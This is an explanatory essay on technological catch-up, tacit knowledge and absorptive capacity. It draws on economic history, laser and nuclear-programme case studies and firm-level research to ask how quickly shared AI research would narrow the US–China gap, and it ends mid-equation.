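# Absorptive Capacity and the Speed at Which Transferred Know-How Closes a Technology Gap

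## Technology gaps, know-how and the question for AI

Technological catch-up is the process by which a country, company or laboratory with a weaker version of a technology draws level with whoever has the best one. Economists call the one ahead the leader and the one trying to catch up the follower. A follower can advance through its own research or by learning from the leader. Progress made by learning from the leader is called diffusion, and it can happen through publications, purchased machines, hired engineers, licences, espionage or gifts.

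Diffusion spreads know-how, which is everything people must know to make a technology work. Papers, drawings, code and manuals hold the codified part, in a form that others can use. Tacit knowledge lies in people's skill and judgment, and passes on mainly when people work together. Know-how produces nothing without complementary inputs, meaning the machines, materials, chips, energy and suppliers needed to apply it. Even perfect instructions for a steel mill will not produce steel if there is no ore or if the engineers cannot follow them. Such engineers lack what economists call absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise, assimilate and apply outside knowledge.

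Some transfers of know-how have closed a gap within a few years and others have hardly moved it. Artificial intelligence now poses the same problem in a sharp form, because Chinese developers have strong researchers and fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. How much faster would they advance if they knew everything the American laboratories know? (Whether anyone ought to tell them is a separate matter.)

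### Gap, lag and catch-up time

News reports often give a single number for how far behind a follower is, but that number can mean different things. Suppose the leader scores 100 points on a performance test, the follower scores 88, and both gain 2 points a month. The capability gap, the difference in performance at one moment, is 12 points. The calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, is six months. If the leader had been gaining 4 points a month, the same gap would be a lag of only three months.

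Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. If the follower kept up its present speed of 2 points a month, it would close the 12-point gap in six months. But suppose that half of its progress, 1 point a month, comes from its own research and the other half from diffusion, and that diffusion shrinks in proportion to the gap because there is less left to learn. After six months the follower is still about 2.6 points short, and it draws level after a little more than eight months. If its own research supplied only 0.5 points a month and diffusion initially supplied 1.5, catching up would take about eleven months. Until the leader stops, these two followers look identical because each stays exactly six months behind.

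Published comparisons of AI models measure the follower's gap in capability or its lag in time. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares the best models that anyone can download with the best closed models, which can't be downloaded. In 2026 the downloadable models were four months behind on average, or 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. No leader has stopped, so catch-up time has to be estimated with a model of where the follower's progress comes from. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that is six months behind when a pause in AI development begins. Diffusion fades as the follower approaches the paused leader, so it has to make the remaining progress through its own research, which is slowed by a shortage of compute (the chips and processing time used to develop and run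 AI models). This result follows from the assumption that a follower learns less from a rival the nearer it gets. Economic historians had reached much the same view of countries decades earlier.

### Borrowing and its conditions

The idea that a late start can be an advantage owes most to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), he claimed that industrialisation in a backward country often differed from the leader's in both speed and form. A latecomer could take over methods that others had spent decades developing, and once its growth began it tended to come in a spurt. Thorstein Veblen had come closer, in 1915, to treating such borrowing as easy. As Fagerberg and Godinho summarise his argument in *Innovation and catching-up* (2003), machine technology could pass between countries in definite form, whereas craft skill had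 moved only with skilled people. Gerschenkron thought that modern plants had grown too large and costly to be borrowed so easily, and that latecomers needed new institutions to finance and organise them. A follower could often find a substitute for what it lacked, and Fishlow's *Alexander Gerschenkron* (2003) gives the standard examples, large banks in Germany and the state in Russia.

In *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986), Moses Abramovitz accepted that followers have an advantage but attached a condition to it. When a leader replaces an old machine, the gain reflects only what people have learned since installing the old one. A follower's machine may have been out of date when it arrived, so replacing it can bring a much larger leap. But whatever kept a country behind usually remains and stops it from making the whole leap. Abramovitz said such a country lacks "social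 capability", by which he meant technical competence and the firms, banks and public institutions that can run large-scale production. A country's potential for rapid growth is greatest when it is technologically backward but socially advanced. Abramovitz admitted that nobody knew exactly what social capability meant or how to measure it, though years of schooling could serve as a rough proxy for technical competence.

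The two agree that borrowing can be fast, and differ mainly over how readily a follower can make up for what it lacks. The historical record gives some support to each. Abramovitz used estimates of output per hour worked in 16 industrialised countries between 1870 and 1979. Over the whole period, the countries that started lowest grew fastest almost without exception (a rank correlation of −0.97 between starting level and later growth), and the spread among the followers, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, fell from 0.5 to 0.15. Convergence was not steady. Between 1938 and 1950 the correlation was positive, because war hit the poorer countries harder, and from 1950 to 1979 it was −0.92. Abramovitz also pointed out that the sample is tilted towards convergence, because all 16 countries had industrialised successfully by the end.

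A wider sample looks less encouraging. In Fagerberg and Godinho's figures, income per head in 1960 was about $1,500 in the Philippines and $1,100 in South Korea, at 1990 prices. By 1999 it was $2,300 in the Philippines and $13,200 in South Korea. Both countries started far behind and could in principle borrow technology from the same leading economies, so the size of the initial technology gap cannot explain the difference.

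Abramovitz also found that the other countries, taken together, made no net gain on the United States in more than a century, and that the gap seems to have widened between 1870 and 1929. This was partly because the most rewarding technology of those years required large markets, a great deal of capital and plentiful natural resources, all of which America had. A follower could understand such methods fully and still be badly placed to use them. Frontier AI has a similar bias towards compute, which Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described to TIME as "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress".

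Present-day growth theory can accommodate both men's arguments. In the framework of *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026), the advantage of backwardness eventually brings every country to the frontier's growth rate, but a country with low absorptive capacity remains further behind the frontier. A country can therefore borrow technology heavily and never close the gap, because it may need all that borrowing just to keep pace.

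### What goes into a frontier AI model

A frontier AI model, one whose performance is at or near the best yet reached, is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as numbers, combines them with billions or trillions of other numbers called model weights, and outputs a prediction. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them automatically.

Most of a model's general knowledge comes from pre-training. The developer collects an enormous body of text and code, often with images, and has the model predict the next fragment of each document. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would make them more accurate. A large run takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet good at completing long tasks.

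That ability comes largely from reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or proving a theorem. A grader, such as a set of tests or another model, scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. Developers need huge collections of these tasks, with graders that the model cannot easily fool, and building them is a good part of the work.

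A finished training run also depends on much research that outsiders never see. Staff have to decide which data to keep, how to clean it and in what proportions to mix it. They test design changes on small models and plot scaling curves, which show how performance rises with compute, to judge whether an improvement will still work at full size, and many do not. A technique that does, and that materially improves the system, is called an algorithmic insight. Researchers often express its value as a gain in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data. For example, a method that reaches the same performance with a third of the compute triples effective compute.

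Experiments require chips, so research and compute are hard to separate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, with no separate role for researchers. This is partly a simplification to keep the model tractable, and it is probably too strong, since good researchers waste fewer experiments. Still, it helps show how a leader's results would benefit a follower with few chips. Each result would spare the follower an experiment, or a long series of failed ones, but the follower would need chips again to reach the next insight.

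Handing over know-how is quite different from handing over model weights. The weights of a finished model are a file. Whoever copies the file, and has enough chips to run it, gets the leader's performance at once and need not understand how it came about. They can train the model further for their own purposes, too. But the file contains no training code, no data and no record of the experiments that failed, so it does little to help anyone produce the next generation. With know-how the timing is reversed. A follower that learns the whole recipe has no better model on the first day, and must still prepare data, build tasks and spend months of chip time on training. After that it can apply what it learned to every model it makes. (Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, passes on some of the stronger model's behaviour without either the file or the recipe.)

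### Why the question is live in 2026

Until recently, anyone asking what full access to a rival's AI research would be worth was thinking of espionage. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described in detail an agreement under which the United States and China would see each other's AI research while model weights stayed secured. In an approving post, the blog Planned Obsolescence acknowledged that the United States would give up a huge part of its lead, but did not estimate the loss. Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale, and perhaps no government will ever sign anything like it. An estimate would still matter, because know-how also spreads through theft, publication and researchers who change jobs.

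According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. How much shared research would shorten such a lag depends on tacit knowledge, talent and chips.

If nearly everything a frontier laboratory knows is in its code, scaling curves and written results, then access to the files transfers nearly everything. It transfers much less if success depends on judgment, such as knowing which oddity in a training run is a warning or which promising result on a small model will vanish on a large one. People acquire this judgment slowly, and mostly from colleagues who already have it.

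Talent determines how much of the material the follower can use, and China is strong in talent. But researchers good enough to absorb an algorithmic insight quickly might well have found it themselves before long, in which case sharing it only brings the discovery forward by some months. A weaker follower would have more to learn but would take longer to learn it.

A follower needs chips as well as know-how, and open research does not supply them. Code can cross a border in an afternoon, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts a significant upgrade to a chip factory at about two years, and the largest data centres also take years to build. A follower could make up part of the shortage by pooling its chips, much as Gerschenkron's latecomers used banks and ministries to make up for scarce capital. According to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*,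 the compute that counts is the amount a country concentrates in a single project, and both countries currently divide theirs among many companies and uses.

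## Written and unwritten knowledge, and what it costs to transfer

Collins (2001) credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with introducing the idea that scientists depend on tacit knowledge. The usual example is riding a bicycle. Most people who can do it could not explain how, and children learn by trying, falling off and trying again. If much of the knowledge behind a technology is tacit, a follower could own every document the leader wrote and still be unable to make the technology work.

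### Seven laboratories and one laser

The best-known evidence concerns the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. In the late 1960s physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but an electrical discharge through dense gas tends to collapse into an arc instead of exciting the gas evenly. In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory avoided this by sending very short pulses across the laser's axis. It kept the device secret for two years and announced it in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

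In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one where the laser already worked, by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff. Four of the 12 links through which the technique spread involved somebody moving for a long period. Builders often failed after one visit and had to telephone or go back. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

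Researchers had deliberately withheld some of what was missing from their published papers. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what one publishes is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Many hosts withheld information from visitors more politely, by answering questions truthfully but volunteering nothing, and visitors rarely knew what to ask.

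Other gaps were unintentional. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins described people who worked from a circuit diagram. They naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire from it to the top electrode too long. The wire then had too much inductance (resistance to a sudden change in current) for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited another laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram was correct, but a circuit diagram shows which parts connect, not how far apart they are.

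Written instructions could also be stricter than necessary. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that they needed very precise machining. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both succeeded completely. Collins thought the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other. The inventors could hardly have warned them, because they did not know which features mattered either. One developer had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked.

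Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins admitted that a new, experimental device suited his argument unusually well. He believed the argument also held for theory. A teacher can explain in a week how to solve an equation, but pupils also need to know that x means the same in chalk as in print, and when a capital X means something else. They pick up many such rules over years without anyone stating them. This is plausible, but the laser study cannot show how much such rules slow down a trained researcher. The laboratories also did not all depend equally on the Canadians. A British government laboratory and a French one built the more advanced version of the laser no more than six months after the Canadians, apparently on their own. Even the best instructions could have saved laboratories this capable only a few months.

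### Rebuilding the atomic bomb

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi looked for tacit knowledge in a much larger undertaking, the design of nuclear weapons. Their 1995 study, which forms the last chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), begins with how badly the first designers underestimated the task. By the spring of 1943, physicists understood the principle of an atomic bomb well enough to teach it to new recruits at the Los Alamos laboratory in five lectures. Eugene Wigner, a physicist, had advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the rest would be easy once there was enough plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had guessed in 1942 that the theoretical problems needed three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones. By 1945 the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Most of them worked on practical problems that the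 physicists had barely considered, such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles.

Forty years later, designers had computer programs, some a million lines long. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, who told them that the programs still left out much of the physics. A prediction within 25 per cent of the measured explosive yield counted as pretty good. Designers therefore relied on a feel for which results to trust, which they developed by working with senior colleagues. A newcomer with the right training in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to put everything in a classified textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic". Manufacturing also required judgment. If a component was scratched, the factory asked the designers whether it mattered,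 and in the late 1980s one laboratory answered 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

These people had a motive for stressing judgment, since many of them were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede this, but add that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge, and that the computer specialists did not claim their programs were sufficient, though they might have liked to.

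Other countries' atomic bomb programmes are stronger evidence that documents are not enough. If they were, a country with a detailed description of another country's bomb should have finished its own much sooner than the Americans, who had no such description.

| Programme | Began | First test | Design help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A stolen diagram and description of the American bomb |
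| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Some Soviet data left behind in shredded but legible form |

The Soviet atomic bomb team chose to copy the American design because that seemed safer than using its own. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, later said that the stolen information had hardly reduced the experimental work, and that his people had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. He first asked for 70 staff but needed many times more.

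Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, some of them in central roles. After the war they compiled a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain the principle clearly, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not attack, because twenty people had not seen everything that the 3,000 at Los Alamos did. The British also changed the design because they worried about the safety of taking off with a complete weapon on board, so they never produced the copy they had planned.

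These dates cannot show how much time each country lost for lack of tacit knowledge. Each also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which may have taken longer than the design, and the countries differed in funding and urgency. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, did not have to produce its own material because it could draw on the national stock, and it had access to the Los Alamos documents. It opened in September 1952, its first two bombs failed in 1953, and it had no success until March 1955. But Livermore had deliberately tried an unfamiliar design, so some of the failure was due to the design's novelty.

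However, the designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were more confident that explicit knowledge was adequate for the additional stage of a hydrogen bomb. Moving from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb took the United States seven years, the Soviet Union four, Britain five, China three and France eight. So the share of know-how that is hard to write down seems to vary a lot even between parts of one technology.

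### Unwritten or unwritable

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that most so-called tacit knowledge is merely unwritten. The position of a capacitor is easy to write down, and perhaps nobody had been paid to do it. On this view, a leader that wanted to transfer a technology could hire technical writers, film its engineers at work and record every failed attempt. This would be expensive, but the follower could manage without the visits.

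Collins came across something close to this experiment. A later article on the TEA laser was unusually thorough, with scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and even instructions for making a special tool. When an American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it, the staff began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. The better documentation had evidently reduced the number of questions, but the laboratory still needed someone to answer those that remained.

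Machines can take over skills too. Software now does calculations that rooms full of people once did at Los Alamos, and a buyer gets the skill without learning it. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this moves the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge. They also allow that some of what the early bomb designers lacked may have been ordinary written knowledge from metallurgy or engineering.

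The sceptic is probably right about many individual facts, but less so about whole technologies. People cannot write down what they don't know matters. The early laser builders thought the inductance of a transformer insignificant until an experienced visitor noticed that one laser's success depended on it. How much a manual has to contain also depends on the reader. Its author would have to foresee every sensible mistake a stranger might make, but somebody with the same training will make far fewer. Some know-how also belongs to a group more than to any of its members. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, gives the example of craft knowledge that limits transfers between laboratories. The bomb designers had something similar in the senior colleagues who reviewed every proposal, and a follower that hired a single engineer would get only part of it.

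Estimating speed does not require settling the argument. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, proposed calling information "sticky" when it is costly to acquire, transfer and use in a new place. Stickiness is the extra spending needed to get a piece of information to a particular user in usable form. If that costs $100,000, the information is equally sticky whether the money goes on writing it down, training the receiver or paying a licence fee. Tacit information is therefore only a part of sticky information, as von Hippel points out in *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel*.

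Von Hippel (1994) predicted in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* that when sticky information exists at only one site, people will tend to use that site to solve the problems that require it. The laser builders who kept travelling to working laboratories fit this prediction. So a follower allowed to send researchers to the leader may gain more than one that receives a complete archive.

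### The same company, the same trouble

In ordinary business, a transfer between two units of one company comes closest to the case of a leader that shares willingly, charges no fee and hides nothing, because secrecy and legal obstacles matter much less. Such transfers should be easy, and they often offer large gains. The management researcher Gabriel Szulanski frequently found one unit performing twice as well as a comparable unit of the same firm, and he found gaps as large as ten to one.

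Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, studied 122 attempts to transfer a best practice within eight companies, using 271 observations. He divided each transfer into four stages: the company decides to go ahead, the two units adapt the practice and pass it on, the receiving unit starts to use it and deals with unexpected problems, and the practice becomes routine. He counted a transfer as sticky if its problems kept forcing people to improvise. Szulanski preferred this to measuring cost, because cost reveals difficulty only when compared with what the same transfer would have cost without the problems, which companies almost never know.

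Szulanski found larger barriers to transfer in the knowledge itself and in people's ability to handle it than in motivation, which managers usually blame when a transfer fails. They suspect that one unit is hoarding its methods or that the other rejects anything invented elsewhere. The receiving unit often lacked absorptive capacity, which depends largely on prior knowledge. Relations between the units could also be so difficult that the many small exchanges a transfer requires did not go well. The third major barrier was causal ambiguity, meaning that nobody could say exactly why the practice worked, a problem the laser builders had also faced.

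The measure is based on how difficult a transfer seemed to those involved, so it ranks the obstacles but doesn't show how many months each one added. The ranking still suggests that the main difficulties would remain even without secrecy and ill will.

Jensen and Szulanski, in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, examined 122 internal transfers and found that adapting practices to local conditions made transfers across borders significantly more difficult. Causal ambiguity may explain this, because someone who does not know why a practice works cannot tell which parts are safe to change. The cause could also run the other way, with difficult transfers prompting more adaptation. A follower with different equipment must adapt what it receives even if doing so makes the transfer harder.

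### What imitation costs

Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured the cost of moving a manufacturing technology between plants in different countries as the value of the resources used to make the transfer succeed. This was an important step, because economists had often treated existing knowledge as nearly free to reuse. But Szulanski's objection applies, since there is no natural standard for comparing such costs. A high cost might reflect a difficult transfer or just a large factory.

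The economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, compared the cost of imitating a product with what the innovator had spent on it. Their 1981 study, which Mansfield summarises in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, covered 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms estimated the cost and time of imitating the other 14. Imitation cost included everything from research to building the plant and starting up marketing, and imitation time ran from the start of the imitator's research to the day the product went on sale.

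On average, imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 per cent as long. The imitators worked legally and without the innovator's help, so these figures show what a competent follower can do alone. They presumably understate the saving on research, because an imitator has to pay for a factory much as the innovator did.

The ratios varied widely around their averages. The cost ratio was below 40 or above 90 per cent for about half of the products, and the time ratio was below 40 or above 100 per cent for about half. For roughly one product in seven, imitating cost at least as much as innovating. In many of these cases the innovator had better know-how from long experience with related products, none of which appeared in the patents.

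New drugs were at the other extreme. Without patent protection, a competitor could often have worked out a drug's composition quickly and cheaply and started producing it. Patents therefore raised the cost of imitation by about 30 per cent in drugs, but by only about 7 per cent in electronics and machinery. Differences in how much know-how a rival can learn from the finished product probably explain much of this gap.

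An imitator's delay also depends on when it starts. In the four-year example, a rival that starts on launch day brings out its version 2.8 years later, while one that started a year before the launch trails by only 1.8 years. Learning of the product a year earlier therefore shortens the delay as much as doing the work a year faster. Mansfield and his colleagues found that rivals had imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years of their introduction. For about half of the innovations, the firms believed that a patent had delayed imitators by less than a few months.

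Companies can transfer technology considerably faster when they want to. The share of technologies less than five years old among those that American multinationals transferred to their subsidiaries in developed countries rose from about 27 per cent in 1960–68 to about 75 per cent in 1969–78. This shows that owners had become more willing or able to share recent technology, but the age of a technology at transfer does not indicate how long the subsidiary then needed to master it.

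### Knowing that it works, knowing how, and being able to do it

News that something can be done spreads faster than knowledge of how to do it. Most British laser physicists learned from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970 that the Canadians had built a high-pressure laser. The first journal article appeared in June. No one could build the laser from the note, but it showed them that trying was worth their time, after people had assured the inventors for years that the principle could not work.

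News that a technology works can change governments' plans. The Soviet Union had a modest atomic research effort during the war and made it a top priority only in 1945, after the American bombs showed that the task was feasible. Britain's test in 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build an atomic bomb. A follower also learns which alternatives it can ignore. The Americans had developed uranium and plutonium bombs in parallel because they were not sure either would work. The Soviet team knew that plutonium had worked and could safely concentrate on it first, which MacKenzie and Spinardi say helped considerably.

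Knowing how means having the method, as the Soviet team did once it had the stolen description. The description saved the team from choosing a design, but they still needed four years. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that China had already tested. One of the officials said that receiving a recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try", and Pakistan reportedly took several more years to master one of the main mechanisms.

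Putting written knowledge into practice takes trained people and working equipment, and the equipment is easier to buy. Iraq began its nuclear programme in the mid-1970s. It searched the open literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs and bought advanced machinery from companies in half a dozen Western countries and Japan. By 1991 its designers had drawn up at least five designs, each an improvement on the last, but they had no practical weapon. When international inspectors dismantled the programme after the Gulf War, its greatest weakness proved to be a shortage of skilled personnel, which had held back both uranium separation and bomb design. The programme had also been set back in 1981, when an Israeli air raid disabled the reactor on which it probably depended for plutonium.

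## Absorptive capacity and how it is measured

The standard theory of shortages like Iraq's comes from research on ordinary companies. In *Innovation and Learning*, Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued that research and development (R&D) produces both new results and the ability to use other people's results, known as absorptive capacity. Because learning from others also takes research, they rejected the assumption that existing knowledge is nearly free to reuse.

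### A model of learning from rivals

As Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates the model, the knowledge that firm *i* gains in one period is

$$z_i = M_i + \gamma_i\left(\theta \sum_{j \neq i} M_j + T\right)$$

- $z_i$ is the amount the firm adds to its stock of knowledge.
- $M_i$ is its own investment in research.
- $\sum M_j$ is the research investment of all the other firms in the industry.
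- $\theta$ is the fraction of that research that leaks out, from 0 (perfect secrecy) to 1 (everything becomes public).
- $T$ is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities and government laboratories.
- $\gamma_i$ is the firm's absorptive capacity, the fraction of all this outside knowledge that it can assimilate and exploit. It also lies between 0 and 1.

Absorptive capacity rises with the firm's own research, with diminishing returns, and falls as the knowledge becomes harder to learn. Dreyfus gives it the convenient form $\gamma = 1 - e^{-M/d}$, where $M$ is the firm's own research and $d$ is the difficulty of learning the knowledge.

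Suppose a leader has done 100 units of research and keeps most of it secret, so that $\theta$ is 0.2. A strong follower does 20 units of its own research and a weak one does 4. For simplicity, assume the followers learn nothing from each other or from outside the industry. The leader then opens most of its files, which raises $\theta$ to 0.8 and puts another 60 units of knowledge within reach of both followers. How much each follower absorbs depends on how difficult the knowledge is to learn.

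| Difficulty ($d$) | Strong follower absorbs | Weak follower absorbs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (2) | 60 | 52 | 1.2 |
| Moderate (20) | 38 | 11 | 3.5 |
| Hard (100) | 11 | 2 | 4.6 |

At moderate difficulty, the same disclosure is worth three and a half times as much to the strong follower as to the weak one. With this formula, that ratio can approach but never exceed five, the ratio of the two firms' own research.

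At moderate difficulty, the strong follower learns more from the disclosure, but the weak follower's learning increases by a larger proportion. The disclosure raises the strong follower's total gain in knowledge from about 33 to 71 units, or 2.2 times, and the weak follower's from about 8 to 18, or 2.4 times. The weak follower's proportional increase is larger because its gain without the disclosure was so small. Anyone estimating a speed-up therefore has to specify whether they mean the increase in units or the proportional increase.

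In the model, leaks can also encourage research, contrary to the old prediction that they discourage it. One more unit of research brings the strong follower about 1.4 units of knowledge before the disclosure and about 2.5 afterwards, counting what it helps the firm absorb. Every firm also loses something when its own findings leak, but Cohen and Levinthal showed that the encouragement can outweigh this loss.

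Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, find it unsatisfactory that a firm's absorptive capacity in the model depends on its own research but not on how much there is to absorb. The firm therefore absorbs the same share of the available knowledge, however much there is. They also discuss a formula by Kamien and Zang in which these two factors interact. At the middle setting of the formula's difficulty parameter, quadrupling the rivals' research only doubles what the firm absorbs. That seems more realistic for a large and sudden disclosure, where the receiver's staff would have far more to read than they had time for.

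### Why prior knowledge matters

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) based their explanation on psychology. People store new information by linking it to what they already know, so they learn most easily in areas close to their own. In one experiment, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who had never programmed, partly because they understood the underlying concepts. Experiments on learning also suggest that someone who stops practising one kind of problem before mastering it carries little over to the next kind.

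Cohen and Levinthal also thought that learning existing knowledge and creating new knowledge require much the same preparation. Yet their equation adds a firm's own research to what it absorbs as though the two never overlapped. Suppose the strong follower would soon have discovered half of its 38 units without help. The disclosure is then worth 19 units to it, less than twice what the weak follower gets. The best-prepared receiver still gains the most, but its advantage is smaller than the difference in units absorbed.

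An organisation's absorptive capacity depends on how well its members share knowledge as well as on what each can absorb, because the person who first meets a new idea is often not the one who can use it. Many companies rely on gatekeepers, people who follow outside developments and translate them for colleagues. Gatekeepers are most useful when the outsiders' expertise differs greatly from that of the staff, but the staff still need enough background to follow the translation. In a fast-moving field it is also hard to predict who will need a particular piece of news, so Cohen and Levinthal recommended exposing a fairly broad range of people to outside knowledge. A follower would lose much of the value of a leader's secrets if it let only a few trusted officials see them.

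Diversity of background helps for a similar reason. If nobody knows where the next useful idea will come from, a varied staff is more likely to include someone who recognises it. But people with nothing in common cannot explain their ideas to each other, so Cohen and Levinthal wanted knowledge that partly overlaps. Too much overlap can lead a group to ignore outsiders, and Cohen and Levinthal cite a finding that project groups communicate less with the outside the longer their members have been together. They suggested that an apparent "not invented here" attitude may mean that an idea is too far from what the group knows for anyone to appreciate it. This fits Szulanski's finding that ability mattered more than motivation.

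Cohen and Levinthal argue that a company can buy absorptive capacity only up to a point by hiring experts or taking over another firm, because newcomers don't know the company's particular needs, routines and equipment. They cite research showing that new technical staff take considerable time to integrate, particularly in product and process development.

### Lockout

A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never be able to return, however valuable the field becomes. Cohen and Levinthal called this lockout. Knowledge accumulates, so a firm that misses the early stages must spend more to reach a given level later. It also loses the ability to judge which advances matter, and may not notice that it ought to return. They described the irony that a firm needs some absorptive capacity already in order to value it properly. Capacity therefore depends on a firm's history as well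 as on its present budget. (The equation has no such memory, because it describes a single period.)

Their examples illustrate lockout more than they test it. Robert Reich had criticised the chemical company Monsanto for giving up a type of silicon manufacturing, arguing that "once off the technological escalator it's difficult to get back on". He was expressing a fear about the future, not reporting that a firm had tried to return and failed. A number of firms left the calculator industry when electronics replaced electromechanical parts. Some may have been unable to learn electronics, but others may have decided that the business was no longer profitable.

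A country with a visible rival is also less likely than an isolated firm to overlook what it is missing, as the Soviet reaction to the American bombs showed. But after a long absence from a field, it would still have to pay to rebuild its expertise.

### Potential and realised capacity

A firm can understand an outside idea without benefiting from it, so Zahra and George (2002), in *Absorptive Capacity*, distinguished potential from realised capacity. Potential capacity is the ability to acquire and assimilate knowledge, while realised capacity is the ability to transform that knowledge, by combining it with what the firm already knows, and then apply it.

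The distinction is useful for thinking about transfers but hard to apply to data. Other researchers have argued that firms often assimilate knowledge by using it, without a separate transformation step. Harris and Yan (2018) also point out in *The Measurement of Absorptive Capacity from an Economics Perspective* that realised capacity becomes visible only when a firm's performance improves.

Performance also depends on complementary inputs, so when capacity is measured by results, a shortage of equipment can look like a shortage of skill. A laboratory that fully understood a new training method but had no chips to run it on would appear to have low realised capacity.

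### Do firms spend as if learning mattered?

Cohen and Levinthal could not observe absorptive capacity, so they looked for its effect on research spending. If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more on it where outside knowledge is plentiful and hard to learn. The spending data covered 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms from 1975 to 1977. In a separate survey, research managers had used a seven-point scale to rate how relevant eleven scientific fields were to technical progress in their line of business.

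Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic sciences such as physics are harder for a firm to learn from than applied ones such as metallurgy, because basic researchers do not aim their work at a firm's needs. As they expected, a one-point increase in a basic science's relevance was associated with R&D spending that was higher by about 0.19 per cent of sales, while the same increase for an applied science was associated with spending that was lower by 0.08 per cent of sales. The difference was statistically significant under every estimation method. Computer science, which they had classed as applied, was an exception. Its effect resembled that of some basic sciences, perhaps because the field was moving so fast that keeping up required more research.

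They also looked for cases in which knowledge leaks encourage research. In chemicals and in electrical equipment, R&D spending was higher where firms had more trouble keeping the benefits of their innovations. This result fell just short of statistical significance under one of the estimation methods.

The theory predicts these results, but they are only indirect evidence for it. Basic science might make a firm's own research more productive, and so lead it to spend more on research, even if the firm learned little from anyone else. The regressions also don't measure how much or how quickly any firm learned, and an estimate of catch-up requires such a measure.

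### Do industries that do more research catch up faster?

Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2000), in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, came closer to measuring speed. They followed manufacturing industries in twelve rich countries from 1970 to 1992. For each industry and year they calculated total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that produced it, and treated the country with the highest figure as the frontier. In a simplified notation, their equation for the annual growth of productivity in a follower's industry is

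$$\Delta \ln A_i = \beta\,\Delta \ln A_F + \rho\,\frac{R_i}{Y_i} - \left(\delta_1 + \delta_2\,\frac{R_i}{Y_i}\right)\ln\frac{A_i}{A_F} + \ldots$$

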